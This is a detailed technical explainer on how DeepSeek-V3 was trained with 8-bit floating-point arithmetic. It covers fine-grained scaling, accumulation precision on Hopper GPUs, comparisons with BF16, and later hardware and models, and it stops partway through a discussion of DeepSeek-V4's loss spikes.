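# DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training recipe

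## Why training in 8 bits is difficult

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H800 GPUs. V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each of these layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a router selects eight per token.

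Training in 8 bits is difficult because eight bits allow at most 256 different values, while the quantities in a training run differ in size by many orders of magnitude. When DeepSeek trained V3, developers of large models usually used 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit floating-point numbers, or FP8. It reported that the run was stable and that FP8 had closely matched 16-bit training in smaller tests. It described the run as the first validation of FP8 at extremely large scale and counted FP8 among the measures behind a training cost of $5.576 million.

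### The number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits choose a power of two, and the fraction bits (also called the mantissa) place the number between that power and the next:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction / 2^m)

Here m is the number of fraction bits, and the bias is a constant (7 in the E4M3 format) that allows negative powers of two. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits place the values closer together. Every interval between neighbouring powers of two holds the same number of values, so the steps between values double in size from one interval to the next. In E4M3 the steps are 0.125 between 1 and 2, and 32 between 256 and 448. Near zero the formula changes and the steps stop shrinking, so relative precision falls as values get smaller, and there is nothing between the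 smallest positive value and zero.

FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and E5M2 has five and two. Engineers from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed both as a common standard in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). The table compares them with the 32-bit format FP32 and the 16-bit format BF16.

| Format | Exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Smallest positive value | Step just above 1 |
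|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 |
| E4M3 | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| E5M2 | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range with more widely spaced values. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* explains that this range lets BF16 hold weights, activations and gradients without rescaling. FP8 has a narrower range as well as wider spacing. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) count 17.8 doublings between the smallest and largest values in E4M3 and 31.8 in E5M2. The same count for BF16 is about 261. Under the usual conventions, which reserve bit patterns for infinity and invalid results, E4M3's largest value would be 240. Micikevicius and colleagues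 dropped infinity and used the freed patterns for seven more values, from 256 to 448.

FP8 values are spaced further apart than BF16 values, so rounding to them generally causes larger errors. For example, the closest BF16 value to 0.3952 is 0.3945, an error of 0.2%. The closest E4M3 value is 0.40625 (2.8% off) and the closest E5M2 value is 0.375 (5.1% off). Rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4% in BF16, 6% in E4M3 and 11% in E5M2, except near the bottom of each format's range, where the error can be larger.

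### What the smaller numbers buy

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's GPUs do it in Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices and add up the products. Multiplying numbers with shorter fractions takes less circuitry, and the same wires can carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in a given time. NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary peak rates for the H100, the leading Hopper chip, of about 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 1,000 trillion in BF16. An FP8 number takes one byte instead of BF16's two, so storing data in FP8 halves the memory it needs and the traffic when chips exchange it.

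The gain applies only to work that FP8 can take over, and most of that work sits in the linear layers, where the model multiplies its data by a matrix of weights. The weights are the parameters of the layer. The data are called activations: the numbers that the model computes on the way from its input to its prediction, one row of them per token. Training runs forward through the layers to get a prediction and its error (the loss), and then backward to get the gradients, which give the change in the loss for a small change in each number. For a layer with activations X, weights W and output Y, and with dY for the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, that takes three matrix products:

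- Y = XW, the forward product ("Fprop" in DeepSeek's report), which yields the input of the next layer;
- dX = dY·Wᵀ, the gradient for the layer's input ("Dgrad"), which goes back to the layer before;
- dW = Xᵀ·dY, the gradient for the weights ("Wgrad"), which determines how the weights change.

Training a linear layer requires three matrix products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each needs the same number of multiplications, so the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Running only the forward product at double speed would save at most a sixth of their total time. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed over BF16, according to its report.

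Updating the weights requires more precision than the matrix products do, because each update adds a very small change to a much larger number. Suppose a weight is 1 and each step should add 0.001. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so the sum rounds back to 1, and a thousand such steps leave the weight unchanged. In E4M3, any addition below 0.0625 would be lost in the same way. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in higher precision, apply the updates to it, and make a fresh low-precision copy for the matrix products. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced this practice for FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16. In one of that paper's tests, updating the FP16 weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while an FP32 master copy matched full FP32 training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still calls for FP32 master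 weights in long runs with small updates, though it says short fine-tuning runs often work without them.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, also needs storage. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, called the optimizer states. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts the conventional requirement at 16 bytes per parameter, with four each for the master weight, the gradient and the two averages. For a model with V3's 671 billion parameters, that would come to 10.7 terabytes. The paper reports that the average of the gradient tolerates FP8, since its direction matters more than its exact size, but that the average of the squares needs 16 bits and the master weights at least 16. "FP8 training" thus usually means that the inputs of the large matrix products are in FP8, while much of what the optimizer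 stores is not.

### Scaling factors, overflow and underflow

To make a group of numbers fit the narrow range of FP8, one multiplies all of them by a common scaling factor before rounding and divides it out afterwards. For a group x in E4M3:

s = 448 / (largest absolute value in x)

stored value q = round(s·x), recovered value = q / s

where "round" means going to the nearest E4M3 number. This conversion is quantization. In a matrix product the division can wait until the end. If X has the factor s_X and W has s_W, then

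Y_ij = (1 / (s_X·s_W)) × Σ_k q(X)_ik · q(W)_kj

and the hardware multiplies and adds plain FP8 numbers, with a single correction for each entry of the result. Micikevicius and colleagues point out that this makes the correction very cheap, since each entry sums a long row of products.

If the scaling factor is too large, some scaled values overflow, meaning they exceed 448. The usual remedy is to clip them to 448, which makes the largest numbers in the group too small. If the factor is too small, the small numbers in the group underflow, meaning they fall in the sparse region near zero or round to zero.

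Outliers, values far larger than the rest of their group, cause underflow even when the scaling factor follows the formula exactly. If the largest value in a group is 3.5, then s = 128, and 0.02 is recovered as 0.0195 and 0.0008 as 0.00079. Adding a value of 448 to the group lowers the factor to 1. The 0.02 is still recovered as 0.0195, but the 0.0008 becomes zero.

Floating-point formats tolerate outliers fairly well, as the unchanged 0.0195 shows. In E4M3, a number keeps its full relative precision if it is at least about 1/29,000 of the largest number in its group, and it rounds to zero only below about 1/460,000. Colfax Research's *DeepSeek-R1 and FP8 Mixed-Precision Training* warns that one very large weight could force all the others in its layer to zero. That would take a very extreme weight. It is more likely that the smaller numbers in a group would lose precision. A good scaling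 factor keeps numbers out of the range where rounding error is worse, but it can't remove the ordinary error of up to 6%.

### The usual practice before DeepSeek-V3

For FP16, a single factor on the loss had been enough to lift the gradients of every layer into range, at least for small and medium-sized models. FP8's range is too narrow for one factor to serve all tensors (arrays of numbers, such as weight matrices). Micikevicius and colleagues took a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in BF16 and converted it to E4M3 with one common shift for all its tensors. Several shifts worked when they converted only the inputs of matrix products. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry data past a layer unchanged, no shift was good enough. Even with the standard bias, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

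Researchers usually gave each tensor a single scaling factor. Some gave each row its own, the finest division that *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) found in FP8 training work before V3.

Finding the factor also takes time. The formula needs the largest value in the tensor, so the GPU must read the whole tensor once to find it and again to convert the numbers. Reading memory is slow compared with arithmetic, and NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling* calls the double reading a significant overhead. Delayed scaling avoids the extra read by guessing the factor from the largest values in recent training steps. According to NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling*, the software keeps a list of these values, converts the tensor in one pass and records the new maximum for later. Knowing the factor in advance also lets the GPU convert each piece of a matrix product as soon as it is finished, without first holding the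 whole result in higher precision, as *the state of fp8 training* (2025) explains.

The guess works only while the values stay in a range similar to that of a few steps earlier. If the recent maximum was 3.5 and a 7 turns up, the scaled value is 896, the hardware cuts it to 448, and undoing the scaling gives 3.5, half the true value. Conversely, a single spike keeps the scaling factor too small for as long as it stays in the list of recent maximums. NVIDIA's *Per-Tensor and Per-Block Scaling Strategies for Effective FP8 Training* links this weakness to unstable training in large runs.

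Recomputing the scaling factor at every step avoids bad guesses, but it does not remove outliers within a tensor. NVIDIA lists mixture-of-experts routers as one source of activations that combine dense clusters of small values with rare extreme ones, so the problem is directly relevant to mixture-of-experts models like V3.

Gradients vary in size even more than activations do. The common recipe therefore used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass. The extra exponent bit in E5M2 added 14 doublings of range but made rounding twice as coarse in two of the three matrix products.

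### Rounding the inputs and adding up the products

In addition to the error from rounding its inputs, a matrix product picks up error when the hardware adds up the results of the multiplications. This addition, called accumulation, is normally done in FP32 because the sums are long. Each entry of Y is a sum over all the layer's input features, which can number in the thousands, and each entry of dW is a sum over tokens. DeepSeek found that the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits when they add FP8 products. At 14 bits, a running total of 10,000 can change only in steps of 1, so adding 0.4 to it has no effect.

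Rounding to the nearest value sends some inputs up and others down, so these errors partly cancel over a long sum, but the error from accumulation gets worse as the sum gets longer. The DeepSeek report notes that larger models and larger batches lengthen these sums. Better scaling factors don't reduce the accumulation error. It is also easy to miss in research on number formats. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded their inputs to FP8 values but did the arithmetic in a wider format, so their good results are little evidence of how accurately a chip adds.

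DeepSeek addressed rounding error and accumulation error separately. It gave small groups of numbers their own scaling factors to reduce rounding error. To reduce accumulation error, it moved partial sums at short intervals to the GPU's CUDA cores, which are slower but add in full FP32. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company asked chip makers to address both problems in hardware, with more precise accumulation and Tensor Cores that can apply the scaling factors of small groups themselves.

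## How the recipe scales and adds numbers

### The parts that run in FP8

DeepSeek computed the three matrix products of each linear layer (Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad) from FP8 inputs, with outputs in BF16 or FP32, and left most other computation in 16 or 32 bits. The table follows the precision map in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Part of the model or of the training state | Format |
|---|---|
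| Inputs of the three products in a linear layer | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Outputs of those products | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embedding (turns tokens into vectors) and output head (turns vectors into predictions) | BF16 or FP32 |
| Expert gating, normalization, attention operators | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and weight gradients | FP32 |
| Adam's two running averages | BF16 |

DeepSeek says it made the exceptions because some operations are sensitive to rounding and others take so little compute that higher precision hardly slows training. Expert gating is sensitive because the router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a small rounding error can change the order of two experts with similar scores. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, recommends FP32 for the router because noise in the scores could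 destabilize training.

The attention operators compare tokens with one another, and their output feeds into a linear layer. The backward pass uses this output for both the attention operators and the linear layer, so as a precaution DeepSeek also stored it in a custom 12-bit format, with five exponent bits and six fraction bits, instead of in FP8.

### Scaling in tiles and blocks

To limit the effect of outliers, DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scaling factor. For activations and their gradients, each group is a tile of 1×128 values, which covers one token and 128 consecutive features. For weights, each group is a block of 128×128 values, which covers 128 input features and 128 output features. Between layers, V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, which fill 56 tiles.

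Suppose an activation tensor contains an outlier of 1,000 and a value of 0.002. A single scaling factor for the whole tensor would be 448 / 1,000 = 0.448. The small value becomes 0.000896, which is less than half of E4M3's smallest positive number (0.00195), so it rounds to zero. Now suppose the small value is in a tile with a maximum of 0.5. The factor for that tile is 448 / 0.5 = 896, so the scaled value is 1.792, and the nearest E4M3 number is 1.75. Dividing 1.75 by 896 gives 0.00195, an error of about 2%.

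The example is extreme, since the outlier is 500,000 times as large as the value it erases. Less extreme values lose precision instead. Under the tensor-wide factor, 0.02 comes back as 0.0218, which is 9% off, while under the tile's factor it comes back as 0.0201. With per-tile scaling, the outlier harms only the 127 other values in its tile.

DeepSeek computed each scaling factor from the current values instead of estimating it from earlier steps, as delayed scaling does, because it wanted accurate factors and a simpler system. Small groups make this easier because the GPU needs only 128 activations to find a tile's maximum, not the whole tensor. NVIDIA's *FP8 Blockwise Scaling* adds that GPUs holding different parts of a tensor don't have to synchronize a common factor. On Hopper, however, the GPU still has to read 128 BF16 values from its main memory, write them back as FP8, and read them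 again for the matrix product. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build hardware that converts the values during the transfer from memory.

Fine scaling also allowed DeepSeek to drop E5M2, the usual format for gradients. Values vary less within a group of 128 neighbours than within a whole tensor, so DeepSeek judged that E4M3 had enough range and used it for every tensor. This gave the matrix multiplications in the backward pass one more fraction bit than E5M2 would have.

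Later tests by Mishra and colleagues support the choice of E4M3 for activation gradients, although they used groups of 32 values. E4M3 and E5M2 did about equally well in a model with 843 million parameters, but E5M2 gave substantially worse predictions in one with 8 billion.

### Why the backward pass needs different tiles

A scaling factor is easy to factor out of a sum only if all the terms share it, so each group of values that shares a factor must run along the dimension that the matrix product sums over. The forward product, Y = XW, sums over input features, so X can use 1×128 tiles, which cover one token and 128 features. The weight-gradient product (Wgrad), dW = Xᵀ·dY, sums over tokens, so it needs 128×1 tiles, which cover 128 tokens and one feature. The gradient dY also needs both shapes, because the input-gradient product (Dgrad) sums over output features and Wgrad sums over tokens.

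Weights don't have this problem. A square block of weights contains the same values after the matrix is transposed, so its scaling factor stays valid.

DeepSeek stored activations from the forward pass as quantized 1×128 tiles. In the backward pass, it undid the scaling, transposed the matrix and quantized it again in 128×1 tiles. The second quantization rounds numbers that were already rounded, generally to a different set of possible values. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls the result double quantization error.

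For example, a value of 0.3 in a row tile with a maximum of 0.5 is multiplied by a factor of 896 to give 268.8. E4M3 rounds this to 256, which represents 0.2857. If the column tile has a maximum of 0.7, its factor is 640, so 0.2857 becomes 182.9, rounds to 176 and comes back as 0.275, more than 8% below the original 0.3. Quantizing 0.3 directly in the column tile would have caused no error, because the scaled value, 192, is an exact E4M3 number.

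Power-of-two factors prevent the second error. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. With a factor of 512, 0.3 becomes 153.6 and rounds to 160, which represents 0.3125. If the column tile has a factor of 256, the stored number becomes 80, which E4M3 can also represent exactly, so the value is still 0.3125. Wang and colleagues show algebraically that this works whenever the new exponent stays within the format's range.

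DeepSeek used power-of-two scaling factors for the input of the linear layer after attention, for the activations sent to the experts in FP8, and for some of the gradients. Wang and colleagues criticize the V3 procedure for repeated quantization, which they think can harm stability. The criticism applies less to tensors with power-of-two factors, which avoid the second rounding error. These tensors still have to be converted, however, and by their count a mixture-of-experts layer goes through up to twelve conversions into or out of FP8 in one forward and backward pass. Wang and colleagues propose transposing the FP8 data directly, changing the exponent bits so that all the tiles in a 128×128 square share the factor of the tile with the largest values.

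### The shortcut that failed

If activations and gradients were scaled in square blocks, the backward pass would only have to transpose them. DeepSeek tried square blocks for the tensors used in Dgrad, but training diverged for a mixture-of-experts model with about 16 billion parameters in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

DeepSeek hypothesizes that activation gradients differ greatly between tokens. A 1×128 tile holds values from one token, so a token with very large gradients affects only itself. A 128×128 block holds values from 128 tokens, and the token with the largest gradients sets the scaling factor for all of them, so the other tokens' gradients lose precision or become zero. Dgrad is especially vulnerable to these errors because each layer computes its gradient from that of the layer above, so an error near the output passes through all the layers below.

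The explanation fits the result, but DeepSeek inferred it from the failure and reported no test that isolates the cause. The experiment also concerns Dgrad in particular, so it does not rule out a shared factor for the Wgrad copy, which is where Wang and colleagues use one. An error in that copy affects the update of one layer's weights and does not spread to the gradients of earlier layers.

### How Hopper adds FP8 products

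Good scaling keeps the inputs to the matrix product accurate, but DeepSeek found that the H800's Tensor Cores then lost accuracy when adding up the results. The cores handle 32 products at a time. Before adding, they shift every product to the exponent of the largest, keep the top 14 bits of each and cut off the rest. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the figure as 13 fraction bits. The two figures agree because the 14-bit figure also counts the leading 1 in front of a floating-point number's fraction.

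With 13 fraction bits, the Tensor Core can hold a running total between 1,024 and 2,048 only in steps of 1,024 / 2¹³ = 0.125. If the next contribution is 0.7, the hardware truncates it to 0.625, whereas rounding to the nearest step would give 0.75. Truncation always moves a number toward zero, so when most of the contributions have the same sign, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

In a preliminary test, DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, so each entry of the result was a sum of 4,096 products. The relative error was nearly 2% in the worst entry. Sums of this length are ordinary in V3, whose layers often sum over 7,168 features.

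Independent tests confirm the 13 bits. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) tested eleven NVIDIA GPUs with inputs chosen to reveal single bits. To measure the adder's width, they gave it one product equal to 1 and two tiny ones, then enlarged the tiny ones until they affected the result. This pointed to 13 fraction bits on the H100 and H200, as on NVIDIA's Ada chips. They also found that the Hopper chips add 32 products at once and truncate. They refined software models of the units until the outputs matched the hardware bit for bit on large sets of random inputs. They did not test the H800, but it is also a Hopper chip, and DeepSeek had measured it directly.

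In this model, the hardware aligns the running total with the 32 new products, so it truncates each product separately before adding any of them. If the total is 1,500 and each product is 0.1, every product is below the step of 0.125 and rounds down to zero, so the total stays at 1,500 instead of rising to 1,503.2.

On Hopper chips, only the fast FP8 instructions have this weakness. For BF16 inputs, Khattak and Mikaitis found 25 fraction bits on the same chips. FP8 data sent through an older instruction also avoids the problem, because Hopper first converts it to FP16 and uses the more precise adder. A test using that instruction would therefore have missed the fault. NVIDIA's instruction manual does not give the exact width. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the manual puts the precision of Hopper's fast FP8 accumulation between half (FP16) and single (FP32).

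Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SageAttention2*, came across the same limit while speeding up the attention operators of trained models. They found that a nominally FP32 accumulator had 22 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 13 for the fraction. Their remedy, which was close to DeepSeek's, was to add the result of each block of the computation to a separate total in FP32.

### Promotion to the CUDA cores

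DeepSeek's remedy, promotion, keeps the sums inside the Tensor Cores short. For each stretch of 128 elements along the inner dimension, the procedure is as follows:

1. A warpgroup, a set of 128 threads that drive the Tensor Cores together, issues four matrix instructions. Each covers 32 elements, and the Tensor Cores add up the results at their limited precision.
2. The threads copy the partial sums into FP32 registers for the CUDA cores.
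3. The CUDA cores multiply each partial sum by the inverses of the two scaling factors, one from the activation tile and one from the weight block.
4. The CUDA cores add the result to a running total in FP32, and the Tensor Cores start a new partial sum for the next 128 elements.

A sum of 4,096 products thus becomes 32 partial sums. If the final total is about 1,500, the partial sums average about 47. The Tensor Cores work in steps of 0.0039 for values between 32 and 64, so a contribution of 0.7 becomes 0.699 instead of 0.625. The large total exists only in FP32, where the step at that size is about 0.0001.

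The Tensor Cores would be idle during copying and rescaling if only one warpgroup were running. On the H800, two usually run at once, so one can issue matrix instructions while the other copies and rescales its partial sums. DeepSeek found that 128 elements was the shortest interval between copies that clearly improved precision without much overhead. A shorter interval would make the partial sums more accurate but interrupt the matrix instructions more often.

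The same stop serves the fine-grained scaling. With one factor per tensor, the correction can wait until the sum is complete. With tiles and blocks, the factors change every 128 elements:

Y_ij = Σ_g [1 / (s_X(i,g) · s_W(g,J))] × Σ_(k in g) q(X)_ik · q(W)_kj

Here g runs over the groups of 128 input features, and J is the block of output features that contains j. The terms of each inner sum share one pair of scaling factors, so that sum can stay in the Tensor Cores. The outer sum combines numbers on different scales, so each partial sum must be rescaled before it is added to the others. Hopper's Tensor Cores can't apply these factors, so the partial sums would have to leave them every 128 elements even if they added exactly. Promotion already moves the partial sums out, so rescaling adds only one multiplication for each.

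Splitting long sums is an older idea than the recipe. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) describes the loss of small numbers in a large total, known as swamping, and adds the products in chunks to avoid it. Colfax Research points out that CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library for matrix products, had offered promotion for FP8 since version 3.2. DeepSeek cites CUTLASS as the source of the technique. DeepSeek added separate scaling factors along the inner dimension, which standard FP8 matrix products did not support. It later released its code for matrix products with this scaling as a library, *DeepGEMM*, which at first ran only on Hopper.

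DeepSeek's accounts of the overhead differ. In its 2024 report, DeepSeek called the extra computation minimal but noted that moving the data still limited efficiency. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* called the overhead of moving the partial sums large. It also described promotion as a compromise forced by the hardware, since the additions within each group of 128 still have only 13 fraction bits.

### What newer hardware has taken over

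NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, does both the scaling and the adding inside the Tensor Core. Its MXFP8 format divides a tensor into groups of 32 consecutive values, each with an 8-bit scaling factor that is always a power of two. The Tensor Cores read these factors along with the FP8 values and apply them during the multiplication, so the partial sums no longer have to be moved out of the Tensor Cores for scaling. The adder is also more precise. Khattak and Mikaitis measured 25 fraction bits for FP8 inputs on the B200, a Blackwell chip, compared with 13 on Hopper.

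MXFP8 scaling factors must be powers of two, but the ideal factor seldom is, so it has to be rounded. Suppose the largest value in a group is 500. Dividing it by 448 gives 1.12, so the hardware must divide the group by either 1 or 2. The original specification of the format in effect rounds down to 1, and the 500 is clipped to 448. Mishra and colleagues round up to 2, so that nothing overflows. In their tests on a model with 843 million parameters, rounding up removed training problems that had appeared with the original rule.

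MXFP8 still needs two groupings. It groups weights, too, in rows of 32 rather than in square blocks like DeepSeek's, so software has to keep two quantized copies of every tensor. NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* explains that the company's software makes both copies from the high-precision original, which avoids double quantization but takes more storage.

In its Megatron Core report of March 2026, NVIDIA makes MXFP8 the default form of FP8 training on Blackwell. On Hopper it still recommends the blockwise recipe, which uses DeepSeek's 1×128 tiles and 128×128 blocks, with E4M3 throughout. It names MiniMax-M2 and Ant Ling-2.0 among the other large models trained with this recipe. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Blackwell can run the blockwise recipe only by emulating it with MXFP8, which requires power-of-two scaling factors.

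## Whether it matched 16-bit training, and whether it was first

The evidence only partly supports DeepSeek's claims that FP8 matched BF16, that V3's training was stable, and that the run was the first of its kind.

### The comparisons with BF16

DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss at both sizes, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal randomness of training. DeepSeek gave no figure for that randomness, such as the spread in loss between BF16 runs that differ only in their random seed.

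One way to judge a gap of 0.25% is to ask how much extra training would close it. Loss falls slowly as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α). Closing the gap therefore multiplies the compute by

1.0025^(1/α)

If α is 0.05, the factor is 1.05, so the gap is equivalent to about 5% of the compute. The result depends heavily on that assumed exponent. If instead the loss is 2.0, training can never push it below 1.7, and the remaining 0.3 falls with an exponent of 0.15, the same gap is equivalent to about 12%. Both figures are upper limits, because DeepSeek reported only that the gap stayed below 0.25%. That much extra compute would be small next to FP8's theoretical doubling of speed, but it would offset a noticeable share of the smaller gains that developers get in practice.

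Older results suggest that a small cost may be real. Micikevicius and colleagues trained GPT-type language models in 16 bits and again with the inputs of the matrix products rounded to FP8. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so their published perplexities also give the gap in loss:

| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, FP8 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.14 | 19.24 | 0.18% |
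| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 | 0.16% |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 | 0.20% |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 | 0.21% |
| 175 billion (at 75% of training) | 6.65 | 6.68 | 0.24% |

FP8 was slightly worse at all five model sizes. Micikevicius and colleagues attribute these differences to run-to-run noise, but noise alone would probably have favoured FP8 at one or two of the sizes. FP8 did do better in one of their two tests with another architecture, Transformer-XL. The gap appears to grow with model size, but this means little because the published perplexities have only two decimals. V3's finer scaling may also do better than the coarser scaling used in these tests.

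DeepSeek did not train V3 in BF16 for comparison. It explains in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that it tested each technique on small models, tuned it slightly at large scale and then combined them all in a single full run, because repeated tests at full size would have cost too much. V3's pre-training covered 11 times as many tokens as the longer comparison run and needed about 27 times as much compute as the larger one. The compute estimate uses DeepSeek's counts of 250 billion operations per training token for V3 and 155 billion for DeepSeek-V2, which the larger comparison model resembled.

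### Evidence from longer runs

FP8 training can fail late, so the length of a test run matters. *To FP8 and Back Again*, by researchers at NAVER Cloud, reports that Fishman and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters began to diverge in FP8 after 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek's own failed experiment with square blocks ran for about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek's comparisons with BF16 ran well past both token counts, which makes them more convincing than many later tests. For example, *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports nearly identical losses in FP8 and BF16 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that test covered only 160 billion tokens of additional training.

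The best evidence for a run as long as V3's comes from NVIDIA, where Mishra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, once in BF16 and once in MXFP8, Blackwell's 8-bit format. Perplexity on text held out from training differed by less than 0.5% throughout, and scores matched on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on nine reasoning benchmarks. A 0.5% perplexity gap is a loss gap of 0.005, or 0.25% of a loss of 2, so the match is about as close as the one DeepSeek reported.

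The NVIDIA run did not test the V3 recipe, however. Its scaling groups were a quarter as long as V3's tiles, and the model was far smaller. Like Micikevicius and colleagues, the team only simulated the format, using BF16 arithmetic on Hopper GPUs. The run therefore shows that a model can tolerate the rounding of its inputs for 15 trillion tokens, but it does not test Hopper's imprecise FP8 addition.

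*Apertus* (2025), the report on a pair of open Swiss models, describes a failed switch to FP8. The developers began training both models in BF16, then switched the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens to speed up training. After roughly 300 billion more tokens the loss rose sharply, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued in BF16.

The Apertus team used current scaling, which in NVIDIA's software gives each tensor a single factor computed from its present values. Their failure is evidence against scaling whole tensors, and it fits DeepSeek's reasons for scaling smaller groups of values. It does not show that tiles and blocks would have saved the run, because the Apertus model, unlike V3, had also trained on trillions of tokens in BF16 before switching to FP8.

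### The demand for stricter tests

The NAVER researchers want developers to show that FP8 is as robust as BF16 across random seeds, learning rates and datasets. They argue that a pair of matching loss curves is not enough, because FP8 is worth using only if it saves money, and restarts or a long search for working settings can use up the savings.

Their own experiments show why the dataset matters. They tested MS-AMP, the software that Peng and colleagues published with FP8-LM, on two models with about 120 million parameters each. A Llama-type model trained on a carefully filtered collection of web pages learned equally well in FP8 and BF16. A GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset had a higher loss in FP8 than in BF16, and six times as many training steps did not close the gap.

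They also simulated formats with fewer fraction bits than BF16 but the same eight exponent bits. With three or four fraction bits, 7-billion-parameter models diverged within 5,000 steps. E4M3, which V3 uses, also has three, but the simulation was harsher than V3's recipe in two ways. It cut off the surplus bits instead of rounding, and it also shortened the outputs of the matrix products, which V3 keeps in BF16 or FP32.

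BF16 training isn't perfectly stable either. In short GPT-2 runs that differed only in their seed, 18 of 188 diverged in BF16, while none of 70 diverged in TF32, a format with three more fraction bits. A method that fails one time in ten will usually succeed in a single run, so one success is weak evidence that the method is stable.

By this standard DeepSeek's evidence is thin, since it reported one pair of runs at each size and no repeats with other seeds or learning rates. The NAVER researchers took V3's unusual design as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not been economical, because DeepSeek would otherwise have had no need to write its own code for matrix products. They did not conclude that V3's recipe was unsound. They also pointed out that only a BF16 run of the same model can show that FP8 did not make the model worse, and that doing this run defeats the purpose of using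 FP8.

### What the stability claim covers

DeepSeek wrote that it "did not experience any irrecoverable loss spikes or perform any rollbacks" while training V3. This allows for any number of spikes after which the loss returned to its earlier course without intervention. The V3 report shows loss curves only for the smaller comparison runs, so readers can't see how smooth the full run was. The Apertus team published loss curves for both of its 15-trillion-token BF16 runs, and they show no major spikes.

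V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without the kind of lasting failure that ended the Apertus experiment. This is strong evidence that the recipe can work at that scale, but one successful run doesn't show which parts were necessary. DeepSeek credits the operations it left in higher precision with keeping training stable, and fine scaling and precise accumulation with keeping the gap to BF16 small. It reported that training diverged without narrow tiles for activation gradients, but it reported no such failure from removing any other part. For example, it described no training run without promotion, so it's unclear whether the 2% error it measured in a single matrix product would have harmed the model.

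Later work supports V3's decision to exempt the attention operators from FP8. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) compares FP8 attention in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a training library, with BF16 runs on the same seeds. With FP8 attention, the loss jumped by several nats on all three seeds and stayed high. Moving only the backward pass of attention to BF16 prevented the failure. The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though on only one seed. V3 used higher precision for attention in both passes, although these small models needed it only in the backward pass.

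### DeepSeek-V4's loss spikes

DeepSeek's next generation of models was harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, which DeepSeek trained on 33 and 32 trillion tokens. Loss spikes kept coming back, and rollbacks helped only for a while. DeepSeek found that the spikes consistently went together with outliers in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. It found two remedies, although it says that it doesn't fully understand why they work:

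- Anticipatory Routing selects the experts with a slightly older version of the model's weights, while the rest of the computation uses the current one. This weakens the feedback between the router and the layers it serves. The method makes training about 20% slower while it is on, so the software activates it only after a spike, following a short rollback, and later returns to normal training.
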